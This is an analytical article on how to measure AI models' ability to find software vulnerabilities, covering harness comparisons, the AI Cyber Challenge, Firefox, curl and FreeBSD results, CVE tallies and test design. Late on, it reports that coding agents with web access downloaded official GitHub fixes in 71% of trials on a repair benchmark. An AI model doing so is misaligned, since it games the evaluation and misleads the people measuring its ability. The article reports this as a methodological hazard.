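The recheck also affects the scores. For 12 of the models, Galea Curmi and Wilde examined the 1,350 reports that the recheck had not kept. The models had explicitly rejected 1,232 of these, and later review found that 680 of the rejected reports (55%) were correct. Many were duplicates of a bug that the model had reported elsewhere, so the models lost fewer bugs than that. Counting each run separately, they kept 3,979 confirmed findings and lost 455, or about 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol kept about 98% of its real findings,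 while the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept only 77%. A model that is good at noticing bugs can therefore score badly because it rejects too many of its own correct reports. The audit did not include any of the four models in the second experiment.

### Twenty-four models with one prompt

The table shows half of the models, all with the engineered prompt and no added context. The figures are averages of two runs.

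| Model | Agent program | Security bugs | Ordinary bugs | False security reports | Cost per security bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent | 121.0 | 191.0 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 105.5 | 47.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | mini-SWE-agent | 96.0 | 101.0 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.0 | 74.0 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | OpenCode | 93.5 | 133.0 | 16.8% | $0.05 |
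| Composer-2.5 | Cursor | 91.5 | 32.5 | 11.2% | $0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 86.5 | 26.0 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude | 76.5 | 137.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| GLM-5.1 | mini-SWE-agent | 71.5 | 51.0 | 28.4% | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude | 49.5 | 39.0 | 12.0% | $1.17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | mini-SWE-agent | 21.0 | 1.5 | 20.8% | $0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | mini-SWE-agent | 11.5 | 0.5 | 34.0% | $0.39 |

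Several cheap models found more security bugs than GPT-5.5 did. The costs are not strictly comparable, because some are actual charges and others are estimates from list prices. They also exclude the work of grouping, reviewing and proving the findings. Including that work would narrow the gap between a model that costs 5 cents per bug and one that costs a dollar.

One of the cleanest comparisons is between Qwen 3.8 and Gemma, two small models that ran in mini-SWE-agent with the same prompt. Qwen found 96 security bugs per run and Gemma found 21. None of the changes to the prompt or context made nearly as much difference to Gemma's results. Cheap models can do well here, but results depend heavily on which one is used.

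Conduit has no complete list of its bugs, so nobody can calculate what share of them each model found. *DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) tested DeepSec on a different, undisclosed codebase with a list of 231 findings that people had judged. The models examined 50 files, and the results are medians of three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol found the most, 71 (30.7%). GPT-5.5 found 41, Kimi K3 34 and GLM-5.2 20, each at its better setting.

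These results are less favourable to cheap models. GPT-5.6 Luna again beat GPT-5.5, with 53 findings to 41, but it cost a little over half as much ($24.59 against $43.42), whereas on Conduit a Luna run cost about a ninth as much as a GPT-5.5 run. The smaller saving may be partly because Luna ran at a higher reasoning setting in Ubl and Dodds's test. The saving from choosing a cheaper model thus depends on the codebase and the settings as well as the model.

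### Eight conditions for four models

The second experiment changes only the investigation step. The minimal prompt is an instruction to review the code for vulnerabilities, with little added beyond rules about which files to skip and a rule against running anything. The model still gets DeepSec's choice of files, an agent program and the recheck, so the experiment measures how much a better prompt and more context add to an existing harness. It doesn't measure the value of having a harness.

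Besides the role, table and advice already mentioned, the engineered prompt contains a severity scale and a list of ways to bypass login checks. The other six conditions all add some material to this prompt:

- **CodeQL graph:** a call graph built with CodeQL, which turns source code into a database that can be searched, plus notes on where outside input enters, which risky operations it might reach and which checks it passes.
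- **Trailmark graph:** the same kind of material, built with a different program.
- **Graph tool:** a shortened graph that the model can query for more detail.
- **Notes only:** the notes on inputs, risky operations and checks, without the graph.
- **Project documents:** excerpts from documentation and configuration files, without a graph or notes.
- **Combined:** the Trailmark graph, the notes and the documents together.

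The table gives the average number of confirmed security bugs per run, with the false-report rate in brackets.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Composer-2.5 | GLM-5.1 | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 80.0 (10.0%) | 72.5 (18.4%) | 30.5 (13.3%) | 13.0 (32.3%) |
| Engineered prompt | 86.5 (6.5%) | 91.5 (11.2%) | 71.5 (28.4%) | 21.0 (20.8%) |
| CodeQL graph | 80.0 (5.3%) | 87.0 (18.3%) | 42.0 (29.4%) | 25.5 (32.9%) |
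| Trailmark graph | 91.0 (7.8%) | 73.5 (18.8%) | 40.5 (15.8%) | 23.0 (19.3%) |
| Graph tool | 77.5 (8.1%) | 71.0 (14.7%) | 35.0 (13.7%) | 17.0 (15.8%) |
| Notes only | 86.0 (8.4%) | 67.0 (13.5%) | 35.5 (15.7%) | 18.0 (27.0%) |
| Project documents | 84.0 (6.6%) | 69.0 (16.2%) | 31.5 (14.8%) | 17.5 (17.8%) |
| Combined | 83.5 (9.4%) | 77.5 (18.3%) | 32.0 (20.0%) | 22.5 (25.4%) |

The headline result compares the minimal prompt with the CodeQL graph, which Galea Curmi and Wilde say they chose in advance as the main condition. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the CodeQL graph but found 11 more bugs with the Trailmark graph, the largest gain of any model in that condition. It would therefore be too broad to conclude that a call graph doesn't help the frontier model. The two programs gave the models quite different material. In a sample of 32 batches, CodeQL supplied 702 distinct facts and Trailmark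 280, and only 214 appeared in both sets.

The graph tool did worse than the ready-made Trailmark graph for all four models. GPT-5.5 queried it in every batch, while Gemma did so in only three of 32 batches in each run, and often incorrectly. For Gemma, this condition mostly tested a shorter graph. (The logs don't show whether Composer used the tool at all.)

More findings can also mean more work for the people who check them. With the CodeQL graph, GLM found 11.5 more security bugs per run than with the minimal prompt, but its false-report rate rose from 13.3% to 29.4%. That is about 17 false reports per run instead of 5, or roughly one extra false report for each extra bug. For GPT-5.5, the number of bugs stayed the same but false reports fell by about half, so the graph did help the frontier model, although the headline score doesn't reflect this.

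The percentages also exaggerate the differences among the three weaker models. Their gains were nearly equal, at 50.5 severity points for Composer, 46.5 for Gemma and 42.5 for GLM. Gemma's percentage gain is much larger than Composer's because Gemma started from 54 points and Composer from 258.5. GPT-5.5 gained only six points. A team that wants the most additional bugs would find slightly more by giving the graph to Composer.

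### Prompt or context?

The headline comparison changes the prompt as well as adding the graph. Galea Curmi and Wilde also give raw counts for the engineered prompt alone. The prompt adds 6.5 security bugs for GPT-5.5, 19 for Composer, 41 for GLM and 8 for Gemma. Adding the CodeQL graph then changes the counts by −6.5, −4.5, −29.5 and +4.5, respectively, so only Gemma finds more bugs with the graph than with the prompt alone.

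The paper doesn't give the severity-weighted scores for the engineered prompt, but multiplying each model's score per dollar by its cost per run gives approximate values.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | With CodeQL graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 305.5 | About 335 | 311.5 |
| Composer-2.5 | 258.5 | About 326 | 309.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 118.0 | About 269 | 160.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.0 | About 78 | 100.5 |

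On these figures, the prompt alone raises the score by about 10% for GPT-5.5, 26% for Composer, 128% for GLM and 45% for Gemma. The weaker models still gain more than the stronger ones, but most of the benefit comes from general advice that can be reused without extra work.

The GLM and Composer results are odd, though. All six context conditions include the engineered prompt, yet GLM found 71.5 bugs with the prompt alone and between 31.5 and 42 when anything was added. Adding a few excerpts from the project's documentation is unlikely to have made GLM miss 40 bugs. The costs suggest another explanation. A GLM run cost $70.80 with the engineered prompt alone and between $13.00 and $24.10 in the context conditions, while Composer's cost fell from $19.90 to between $5.10 and $6.80.

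Galea Curmi and Wilde reused the engineered-prompt results from the first experiment instead of running that condition alongside the others. They don't explain the difference in cost. If GLM and Composer did several times more work in the engineered-prompt runs, the budget changed along with the context, and the apparent harm from the graph may result from a smaller budget. This problem doesn't affect the comparison for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, whose costs barely differ between the engineered prompt and the CodeQL graph.

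It is safer to compare the Trailmark graph with the project documents, because both conditions add material to the engineered prompt and their costs are similar. With the graph, GPT-5.5 found 7 more bugs than with the documents (8%), Composer 4.5 more (7%), GLM 9 more (29%) and Gemma 5.5 more (31%). This supports the idea that information about the code's structure brings weaker models a larger *proportional* gain, though GPT-5.5 gained more than Gemma in absolute terms.

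Two runs are too few to settle the matter. Here are the separate results for the headline comparison, in security bugs found:

| Model | Minimal prompt, runs 1 and 2 | CodeQL graph, runs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88, 72 | 78, 82 |
| Composer-2.5 | 74, 71 | 90, 84 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36, 25 | 29, 55 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16, 10 | 26, 25 |

Composer and Gemma did better with the graph in both runs. GLM did worse in the first and much better in the second, so its average gain depends on one good run. GPT-5.5 averaged the same with and without the graph, but with the graph it fell by 10 in the first run and rose by 10 in the second. (The paper's text gives these changes as −17 and +5, which does not match its table.) With that much variation, the experiment could easily have missed a true gain of 10% for GPT-5.5.

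### Was GPT-5.5 at a ceiling?

GPT-5.5 failed to improve even though it had many bugs left to find. With the minimal prompt, it found 80 security bugs per run, out of at least 265 in the code, while GLM-5.3 found 121 with the engineered prompt. GPT-5.5 also missed more than four fifths of the listed findings in Ubl and Dodds's benchmark.

GPT-5.5 also had room to report more bugs. Its ordinary bugs rose from 25.5 per run with the minimal prompt to 33.5 with the CodeQL graph and 40 with the Trailmark graph. Its total for both kinds of bug rose 24%, from 105.5 with the minimal prompt to 131 with the Trailmark graph. The two kinds differ in whether an attacker can reach the bug and do harm with it, so some of the apparently missing benefit for the frontier model may be due to how the bugs were classified.

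Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest that the graph was redundant for GPT-5.5, because it could already work out the connections in the code, or that the longer prompt diluted its attention. Redundancy seems plausible, but the model's ability may not be the only cause. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, a full programming agent, while GLM and Gemma ran in the minimal mini-SWE-agent. A graph of the code could be most useful to whichever model has the poorest tools for exploring it. If so, the experiment would show the same pattern even if the strength of the model made no difference.

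Running GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent, with and without the graph, would separate these explanations. GLM-5.3 would also be a good test because it already runs in mini-SWE-agent and finds more security bugs than GPT-5.5. If the graph helped it a lot, then a strong model alone would not make the graph redundant.

### Overlap between runs and models

No model found all 265 security causes. GLM-5.3 came closest, with 160 (60.4%) over its two runs. Of the 265 causes, 38 (14.3%) were each found by only one of the 24 models, as were 181 of the 511 ordinary bugs (35%). Galea Curmi and Wilde recommend combining models instead of looking for a single best one.

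The 60.4% overstates the case for this, because it compares two runs of one model with 48 runs of all the models. More runs of GLM-5.3 would have found more bugs. Its first run found 127 and its second 115, but only 82 bugs appeared in both. Across the 24 models, an average run found between 68% and 91% of the bugs that the same model found in two runs. These are all confirmed bugs, so the variation is not just noise from false reports. In Snyk's repeated scans, by contrast, the findings that changed from run to run were mostly ones that its conventional scanner had not matched.

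Ecologists use overlap of this kind to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If every bug within a model's reach is equally easy to find, the total within reach is about

(bugs in run 1 × bugs in run 2) / bugs in both.

This gives estimated totals of 178 bugs for GLM-5.3, 120 for GPT-5.5 and 23 for Gemma. The true totals are probably higher, since two runs mostly catch the easier bugs. Still, Gemma found 19 bugs in its first run, and its second run found the same 19 and only four new ones. One GPT-5.5 run costs as much as nearly 500 Gemma runs, but there is little evidence that 500 Gemma runs would find as many bugs. This favours antirez's side of the argument about coverage and depth, at least for Gemma. Luna and Qwen, which are also cheap, don't level off so early.

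It is unclear how much a team gains by running a second model instead of running the best one again. A fair test would compare two runs of GLM-5.3 with one run each of GLM-5.3 and another model, at the same cost. Simecek and colleagues made a similar comparison on known bugs and found only a modest benefit from mixing models. Galea Curmi and Wilde have the data to repeat the comparison on unpublished bugs.

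### A check on CyberGym

To see whether the effect carries over to other code, Galea Curmi and Wilde gave the four models 21 faulty C and C++ files from CyberGym, without descriptions of the bugs. They counted a success when a model found the known bug.

| Model | Base harness | With CodeQL graph |
|---|---|---|
| Composer-2.5 | 17 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 15 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4 | 5 |

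All four models improved, but by only one or two bugs each, and Gemma gained no more than GPT-5.5. The check supports the claim that the graph helps, but gives little evidence about whether it helps weaker models most. The bugs were also public, and each model started with the right file, so the check is further from unguided discovery than the Conduit scans.

"Base harness" here seems to mean the engineered prompt without added context. If so, the graph improved on the engineered prompt for all four models in C and C++, but only for Gemma on Conduit. The difference could come from the language or the type of bug. It could also come from the unusually expensive GLM and Composer runs on Conduit, which may have set the baseline too high. Repeating the engineered-prompt runs for those two models alongside the graph condition would help settle this, and two more runs of each would cost about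 $180 even at the higher prices.

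## Competitions and public records of bugs found

Galea Curmi and Wilde's first experiment changed the models and kept the harness roughly the same. The 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge was nearly the reverse, because seven teams could buy the same models but built different systems. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the challenge from 2023 to 2025, and 42 teams entered. The fullest account of the final is *SoK*, a retrospective by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). Its authors include the organisers' staff and members of three competing teams, including the winner, Team Atlanta.

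### Rules and budgets

The systems ran for about 143 hours. Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, says the rules prohibited human interaction. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. According to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), the systems had no internet access apart from approved commercial models and the resources they needed to run.

The organisers planted 63 bugs in open-source projects written in C and Java. They made most of the bugs by hand, based on older ones, so that no model could have read about them. Thirty-three could be anywhere in a codebase, and the other 30 were in a recent code change, which the system received along with the code. These changes ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines. Checking a recent change is a realistic task for a developer who reviews new code, but being given the change narrows the search as much as a strong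 hint would. The organisers also sent teams 13 alerts like those from a conventional scanner, eight of them correct, which the teams used to guide their searches.

A proof of concept earned up to two points and a patch up to six. Teams could gain or lose up to seven more points depending on how they grouped results by bug. Late answers earned less, and frequent wrong answers reduced the total.

The number of correct proofs of concept in the table follows from each team's submissions and accuracy rate.

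| Team | Final score | Points for finding bugs | Correct proofs of concept | Spent on models | Spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 43 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 28 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 34 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 28 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 28 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
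| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 41 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 1 | $600 | $7,100 |

Team Atlanta won by a wide margin, but only a fifth of its points came from finding bugs. In bug finding, 42-b3yond-6ug came a close second, although it finished sixth overall. Its system relied on conventional fuzzing and program analysis, and used language models only for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs for the fuzzer. It found almost as many bugs as Team Atlanta while spending about a twenty-seventh as much on models. It lost most of its points for patches because of a fault in its submission software.

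Zhang and colleagues note that ranking the teams by spending on models gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by final score. The ranking by bugs found is different. Patches earned more points than proofs of concept, and every team used language models to write patches, so the spending may have contributed more to patching than to finding bugs. Crashes would also produce some of the match between spending and score, because a system that crashes stops both spending money and earning points.

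### Fuzzing, language models and engineering

Zhang and colleagues later ran a conventional fuzzer on the planted bugs to see what fuzzing could find by itself. In three runs of up to six hours per target, it found 34 of the 63 bugs, 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The teams together found 22 of the 29 bugs it missed.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of those 22 to language models, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain used little more than ordinary parallel fuzzing and language-model components, and all three found bugs that the fuzzer missed. Some of these bugs required inputs in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, or inputs that would still trigger the bug after the program decompressed them. Random changes rarely produce such inputs, but a model can infer what is required from the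 source code.

However, 15 of the 22 bugs were in the code changes, so the models helped most when the task had already narrowed down where to look. The fuzzer also had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues ran it only on the test programs that could reach a planted bug, while the competitors had to deal with about 300 test programs. But the fuzzer might have found more with longer runs or better starting inputs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't rerun any team's system without the language models, which would have tested the models' contribution directly.

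Engineering made the biggest difference to the final scores. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but stopped scoring partway through, probably because one large project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory, and its system never recovered. Team Atlanta kept scoring in all seven phases, though its system silently failed on every challenge from one Java project. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system with only plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have placed in the top three.

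Some systems found bugs and then discarded them. One planted bug crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested an input only once rejected valid proofs of concept. Another planted bug needed a different error detector from the usual one, and only Trail of Bits handled it correctly. These failures occurred in the last step of the three-part chain described earlier, and a stronger model would not have fixed them.

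The teams described the balance differently. Georgia Tech, where Team Atlanta is based, describes the winning system as an enhanced fuzzer (Georgia Tech, 2025). But it also quotes the team's leader, Taesoo Kim, as saying that its members began as AI sceptics and now believe in language models for security. Trail of Bits divided the work into small, fixed steps and avoided expensive reasoning models, while Theori gave its models much more freedom. These two teams finished 8.7 points apart, and Theori would have come second without its penalty for wrong answers.

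The model and the harness are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. A language model wrote over 90% of Fuzzing Brain's code. If a model writes the harness, a team with a better model may also get a better harness, and an experiment that holds the harness fixed won't measure this benefit.

Every team had access to the same commercial models, so the gap between 9.6 and 392.8 points must come from the systems and the teams' choices. But much of the gap is due to crashes, so it is weak evidence about which way of finding bugs works best. No team ran its system with a stronger model, so we also can't tell from the scores how much one would have added.

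### Counting the bugs in the challenge

The published counts differ even for this well-documented competition. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reported that the teams found 54 of 70 known bugs, or 77%. DARPA's results page gives 86%, which matches 54 of the 63 bugs in the retrospective. The total may be smaller there because the organisers excluded five projects from scoring. The results page also reports that teams patched 68% of the bugs they identified, but the presentation's 43 patches are 68% of all 63 planted bugs and 80% of the 54 they found.

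The teams also found bugs that nobody had planted. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* counted 18, one of which the project's maintainers had discovered and fixed in parallel, and the retrospective counts 25. Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025) report in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that their system found 28 vulnerabilities in real open-source projects. Six were previously unknown, and the organisers had presumably planted the other 22.

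DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152. At that price, total spending of $359,000 would have paid for roughly 2,400 successes. Without duplicates, the retrospective's figures work out to about 430 correct submissions, or around $830 each. Duplicates may explain the difference, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of concept for one bug.

### Firefox

Mozilla's record is the largest public case in which the model changed while the target stayed the same. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* (2026) reports that scanning with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, and that Mythos Preview then found 271 in Firefox 150. The second count is about 12 times the first, but other things changed besides the model.

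The 22 bugs came from Anthropic's two-week exercise. Mozilla says it built its own harness, on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure, only after fixing the first bugs Anthropic sent in February. Its engineers started small, asking Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes, which are ways out of the restricted process that runs a web page's code in Firefox. They adjusted the prompts and logic as they watched it work, then ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file. They also connected the harness to Mozilla's systems for removing duplicates, ranking bugs and shipping fixes. By the time they switched to Mythos Preview, their harness was much better than the one used to find the first 22 bugs.

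Mozilla credits both the more capable models and its improved techniques, but doesn't say how much each contributed. It says that swapping models is trivial once the pipeline exists, and that each upgrade makes the whole pipeline better at finding, proving and explaining bugs. This suggests that the newer model contributed a lot. Counting the bugs Opus 4.6 found in the finished pipeline, with the same files and budget, would have shown how much.

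Mozilla's figures for April 2026 come a little closer to that comparison. It fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found 111 in other ways. Mozilla says about a third of the 111 were found by Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, and about a third were found by other models in the same pipeline. So Mythos Preview found roughly 308 of the bugs fixed in April, and the other models found about 37. Mozilla doesn't say how many runs each model had, and it may have used the older ones much less after the switch.

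Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It normally assigns the high rating based on the kind of memory error that AddressSanitizer reports, without building an attack. An attacker would need to combine most of these bugs with others to take over Firefox. The rating is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it does not show that a working attack exists.

Counting CVEs would give a very different result. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally under shared CVE numbers, and in Firefox 150 it put 316 of them, including the 271, under three. It separately credited three CVEs to Anthropic for bugs that the company's researchers had reported earlier, so a search for CVEs credited to Anthropic would find those three and miss all 271.

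### curl and the order of searches

Mythos Preview had far less success with curl, but several AI tools had searched the code before it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development, wrote in a mailing-list letter of 17 October 2025 that the project had worked through 809 potential issues from the security companies AISLE and ZeroPath (Stenberg, 2025). About 15% were confirmed problems. He thought the easy fixes were mostly done by then and that further scans would bring diminishing returns.

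By May 2026, those two tools and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. The first report from Mythos Preview came next, and Stenberg (2026) assessed it in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug. They rejected the other three because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. The report described about twenty bugs in all, with very few false positives.

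Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, and said he saw no evidence that it found better bugs than earlier tools. But he noted that the first tools had many more and easier bugs to find, that curl is only one project, and that AI tools in general are much better at finding bugs than conventional analysers.

An invented example shows how much the order in which tools are run can affect the number of bugs each one finds. Suppose a codebase has 80 easy bugs and 20 hard ones. Two tools each find 90% of the easy bugs, but the weaker tool finds 10% of the hard ones and the stronger tool finds 50%. The tools miss bugs independently, and developers fix everything the first tool finds before running the second.

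| Order | Weaker tool finds | Stronger tool finds |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker tool first | 74 | About 16 |
| Stronger tool first | About 8 | 82 |

In the first row, the weaker tool seems more than four times as good as the stronger one. Mythos Preview's twenty bugs, found after hundreds of earlier fixes, therefore don't show whether it is better than the earlier tools, worse, or about the same. Scanning the version of curl from before the first AI searches would help to answer this, although the model might have learned about the fixes in training.

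The way the scan was run is another reason, besides the order, to be cautious about this result. An unnamed person ran it for Stenberg, who never got access to the model. The report describes the method as "hand-driven", with several copies of the model reading files in parallel and a check of each finding against the source code. The scan also used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to look for similar ones. In Anthropic's own harness, by contrast, the model runs the program to check suspected bugs. The report began by stating that new bugs in curl's busiest code were unlikely because curl was so thoroughly tested. That expectation was reasonable, but it may have led the model to search that code less carefully.

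Many more bugs remained in curl. Later that month, Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl up 2026 summary* that twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, already a record for the project. AISLE, which was credited with six, puts the final number at 18. Researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were credited with one each. AISLE says Stenberg's post about Mythos Preview set off a wave of research on curl, so the 18 CVEs came from many people using many tools, while the Mythos report came from a single scan.

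Fort, in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, quotes Stenberg as writing on 24 August that Mythos could find no more bugs and that Codex Security's list was empty. Within days, AISLE found six more CVEs in curl.

These later finds are better evidence for AISLE than its early ones, because it no longer had the advantage of going first. They show that its system could find bugs that Mythos Preview had missed in its scans up to then. Fort makes the same claim about other codebases, including FreeBSD. But any new bug a second searcher finds is by definition one the first missed, and Mythos Preview's single CVE was likewise a bug AISLE had missed. To compare the two systems, someone would have to run both on the same version, with similar budgets, and count the bugs found by both as well as those found by only one.

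AISLE now claims 35 curl CVEs, more than any other organisation in the project's history. The total is high partly because AISLE started early and searched repeatedly. It also does not measure severity, and Stenberg notes that every curl vulnerability found in the last few years has been of low or medium severity. He has suggested that the project might reconsider taking part in Anthropic's OSS-Scanner effort if the findings remain so trivial.

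### FreeBSD's advisories in April 2026

FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April 2026. Fort, in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, copies out the credit line from each.

| Advisory | Subject | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| SA-26:10 | Kernel code for terminals | Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic |
| SA-26:11 | Kernel memory management | Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic |
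| SA-26:12 | Network configuration program | Joshua Rogers of AISLE Research Team |
| SA-26:13 | Starting programs | Ryan of Calif.io |
| SA-26:14 | Firewall | Igor Gabriel Sousa e Souza |
| SA-26:15 | Network configuration program | Joshua Rogers of AISLE Research Team |
| SA-26:16 | Data-exchange library | Joshua Rogers of AISLE Research Team |
| SA-26:17 | Data-exchange library | Mariusz Zaborski |

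In his summary, Fort credits three of the eight to Carlini and three to AISLE, but his table lists only two for Carlini. The third is the advisory for CVE-2026-4747, which FreeBSD published on 26 March and which Fort says he includes to be fair. The count is therefore three to two for AISLE in April, or three each if the period starts a week earlier.

Such a small difference can't show which system is better. The two companies found bugs in different parts of FreeBSD, and neither says how much of the code it searched or what the search cost. AISLE had more than ten other findings that FreeBSD had not yet dealt with. Anthropic may have had a similar backlog, since nearly all its findings were still unpatched in early April. A count of published advisories therefore depends partly on whose reports FreeBSD handled first.

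The credit lines also leave out much of what a fair comparison needs. As with CVE-2026-4747, Carlini's lines don't give a version of Claude, so they don't show that Mythos Preview found the two April bugs. The lines for AISLE name a person and a company but don't mention AI, although Fort says Rogers used AISLE's system. Fort praises Anthropic for being open about its use of Claude but doesn't name the models behind AISLE's system, so some of AISLE's finds may also have come from a Claude model.

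Rogers's contribution is just as unclear. He may have only started the search and sent the reports, or he may also have chosen the programs, rejected the false reports and worked out how an attacker could reach the bugs. Stenberg wrote in his October 2025 letter that curl was continuing to work with "both Joshua and Stanislav" after the first wave of ZeroPath and AISLE findings. If that Joshua is Rogers, he already had experience of finding bugs with AI tools, and he might have some of the same success with any tool he used.

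According to Fort, Colin Percival, who leads FreeBSD's release engineering, said that AI had found the bugs behind six of the eight advisories. Only two of the credit lines mention an AI, so searching the advisories for the names of AI models would miss the other four AI discoveries, including all of AISLE's.

### Tallies of AI discoveries

The security company VulnCheck tries to keep count across the industry. In *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity (2026) says he built a list of CVEs attributed to Anthropic after it announced Mythos Preview. He doesn't explain whether an entry needs a credit line naming Claude or whether a statement from Anthropic is enough. He also compares each supplier's CVE count with the previous year's. Chrome's had risen by 563% and Mozilla's by 157%. Garrity suspects AI explains most of Chrome's increase, but says he has no concrete confirmation of which tools Google used.

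Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports Garrity's later tally for the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. The tally combines his record of Project Glasswing reports with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. The article doesn't say how the Berkeley group decides that a discovery was AI-assisted, or how it treats discoveries to which a person and a model both contributed.

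The rule could change the total a lot. If it requires a credit line that mentions AI, the FreeBSD example suggests the count is far too low. If it accepts any report in which a researcher used a model at some stage, the count will include bugs the researcher might have found anyway. Either way, "AI-assisted" covers both bugs that a model found by itself and bugs where the model only helped write the report.

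According to the same article, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Glasswing, of which only 126 had led to published CVEs. That ratio, about 0.5%, is not a success rate, because many findings were probably still waiting for a maintainer to check or fix them, some may be duplicates or ordinary bugs, and a single CVE can cover more than a hundred bugs, as Mozilla's do. The number of real vulnerabilities lies somewhere between the two figures, and only the maintainers' decisions will narrow the range. CyberScoop adds that none of the major bug-hunting models ran for the whole six months, so the tally also understates how many CVEs such models might produce in that time.

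A single CVE entry can leave out much of the work behind a finding, as one case in Garrity's post shows. The researcher Naveen Sunkavally found a serious flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications, and attackers have since exploited it. He described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". He gave the model only a couple of basic prompts, but he also picked the software, set up a running copy for the model to test against, and decided that the result was worth reporting. He says he always has Claude take a first pass at source code, and that much of what it finds isn't good enough to report. Those searches also take time and money, but CVE counts don't include them.

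## How to test and report a bug-finding claim

An announcement that an AI has found a bug usually makes several claims at once, and they need different tests.

| Claim | Comparison it needs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| This model can find the bug | Faulty code against patched code, without hints | The model reports the bug in both versions, or only with a hint |
| This system can find bugs at a reasonable cost | Confirmed bugs against everything spent, including the time lost on false reports | Checking the reports costs more than the bugs are worth |
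| This model is necessary | Other models with the same harness and budget, and then with a better harness | A cheaper model also finds the bug |

One confirmed discovery made without hints can establish the first claim. A list of successes can't establish the other two, because they depend on how often searches fail and what those failures cost. A report of any of the three must also name the harness. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about one testing configuration if it doesn't say how the testers elicited those abilities.

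### Choosing the bugs

The bugs should be unpublished when the test starts, or at least newer than the training data of every model tested. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) recommends that researchers always state the models' cut-off dates, which lets readers check the second condition. Maintainers are a good source of unpublished bugs because they often have confirmed reports of bugs they haven't fixed yet. The set should mix bugs found by people, fuzzers and several AI systems, because a set found entirely by one AI system would favour models like the one that system uses.

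Testers also have to block internet access, especially for bugs with a public fix. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, gave coding agents web access in early runs of a program-repair benchmark. In 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the official fix from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded those runs. If testers include a hint about an unpublished bug in a prompt to a commercial model, they reveal the bug to the company that runs the model. They therefore need either that company's agreement not to keep the prompts or a model on their own machines.

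If a system reports a real bug outside the chosen set, the testers should count it separately instead of scoring it as a failure.

### Crossing models with harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment and stopping rules. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 program-repair tasks. Changing the harness moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5 points.

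Liu and Han got a very different result on similar tasks, partly because they reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most studies lack. On 45 hard tasks, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13%. Switching harnesses also changed the outcome of 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

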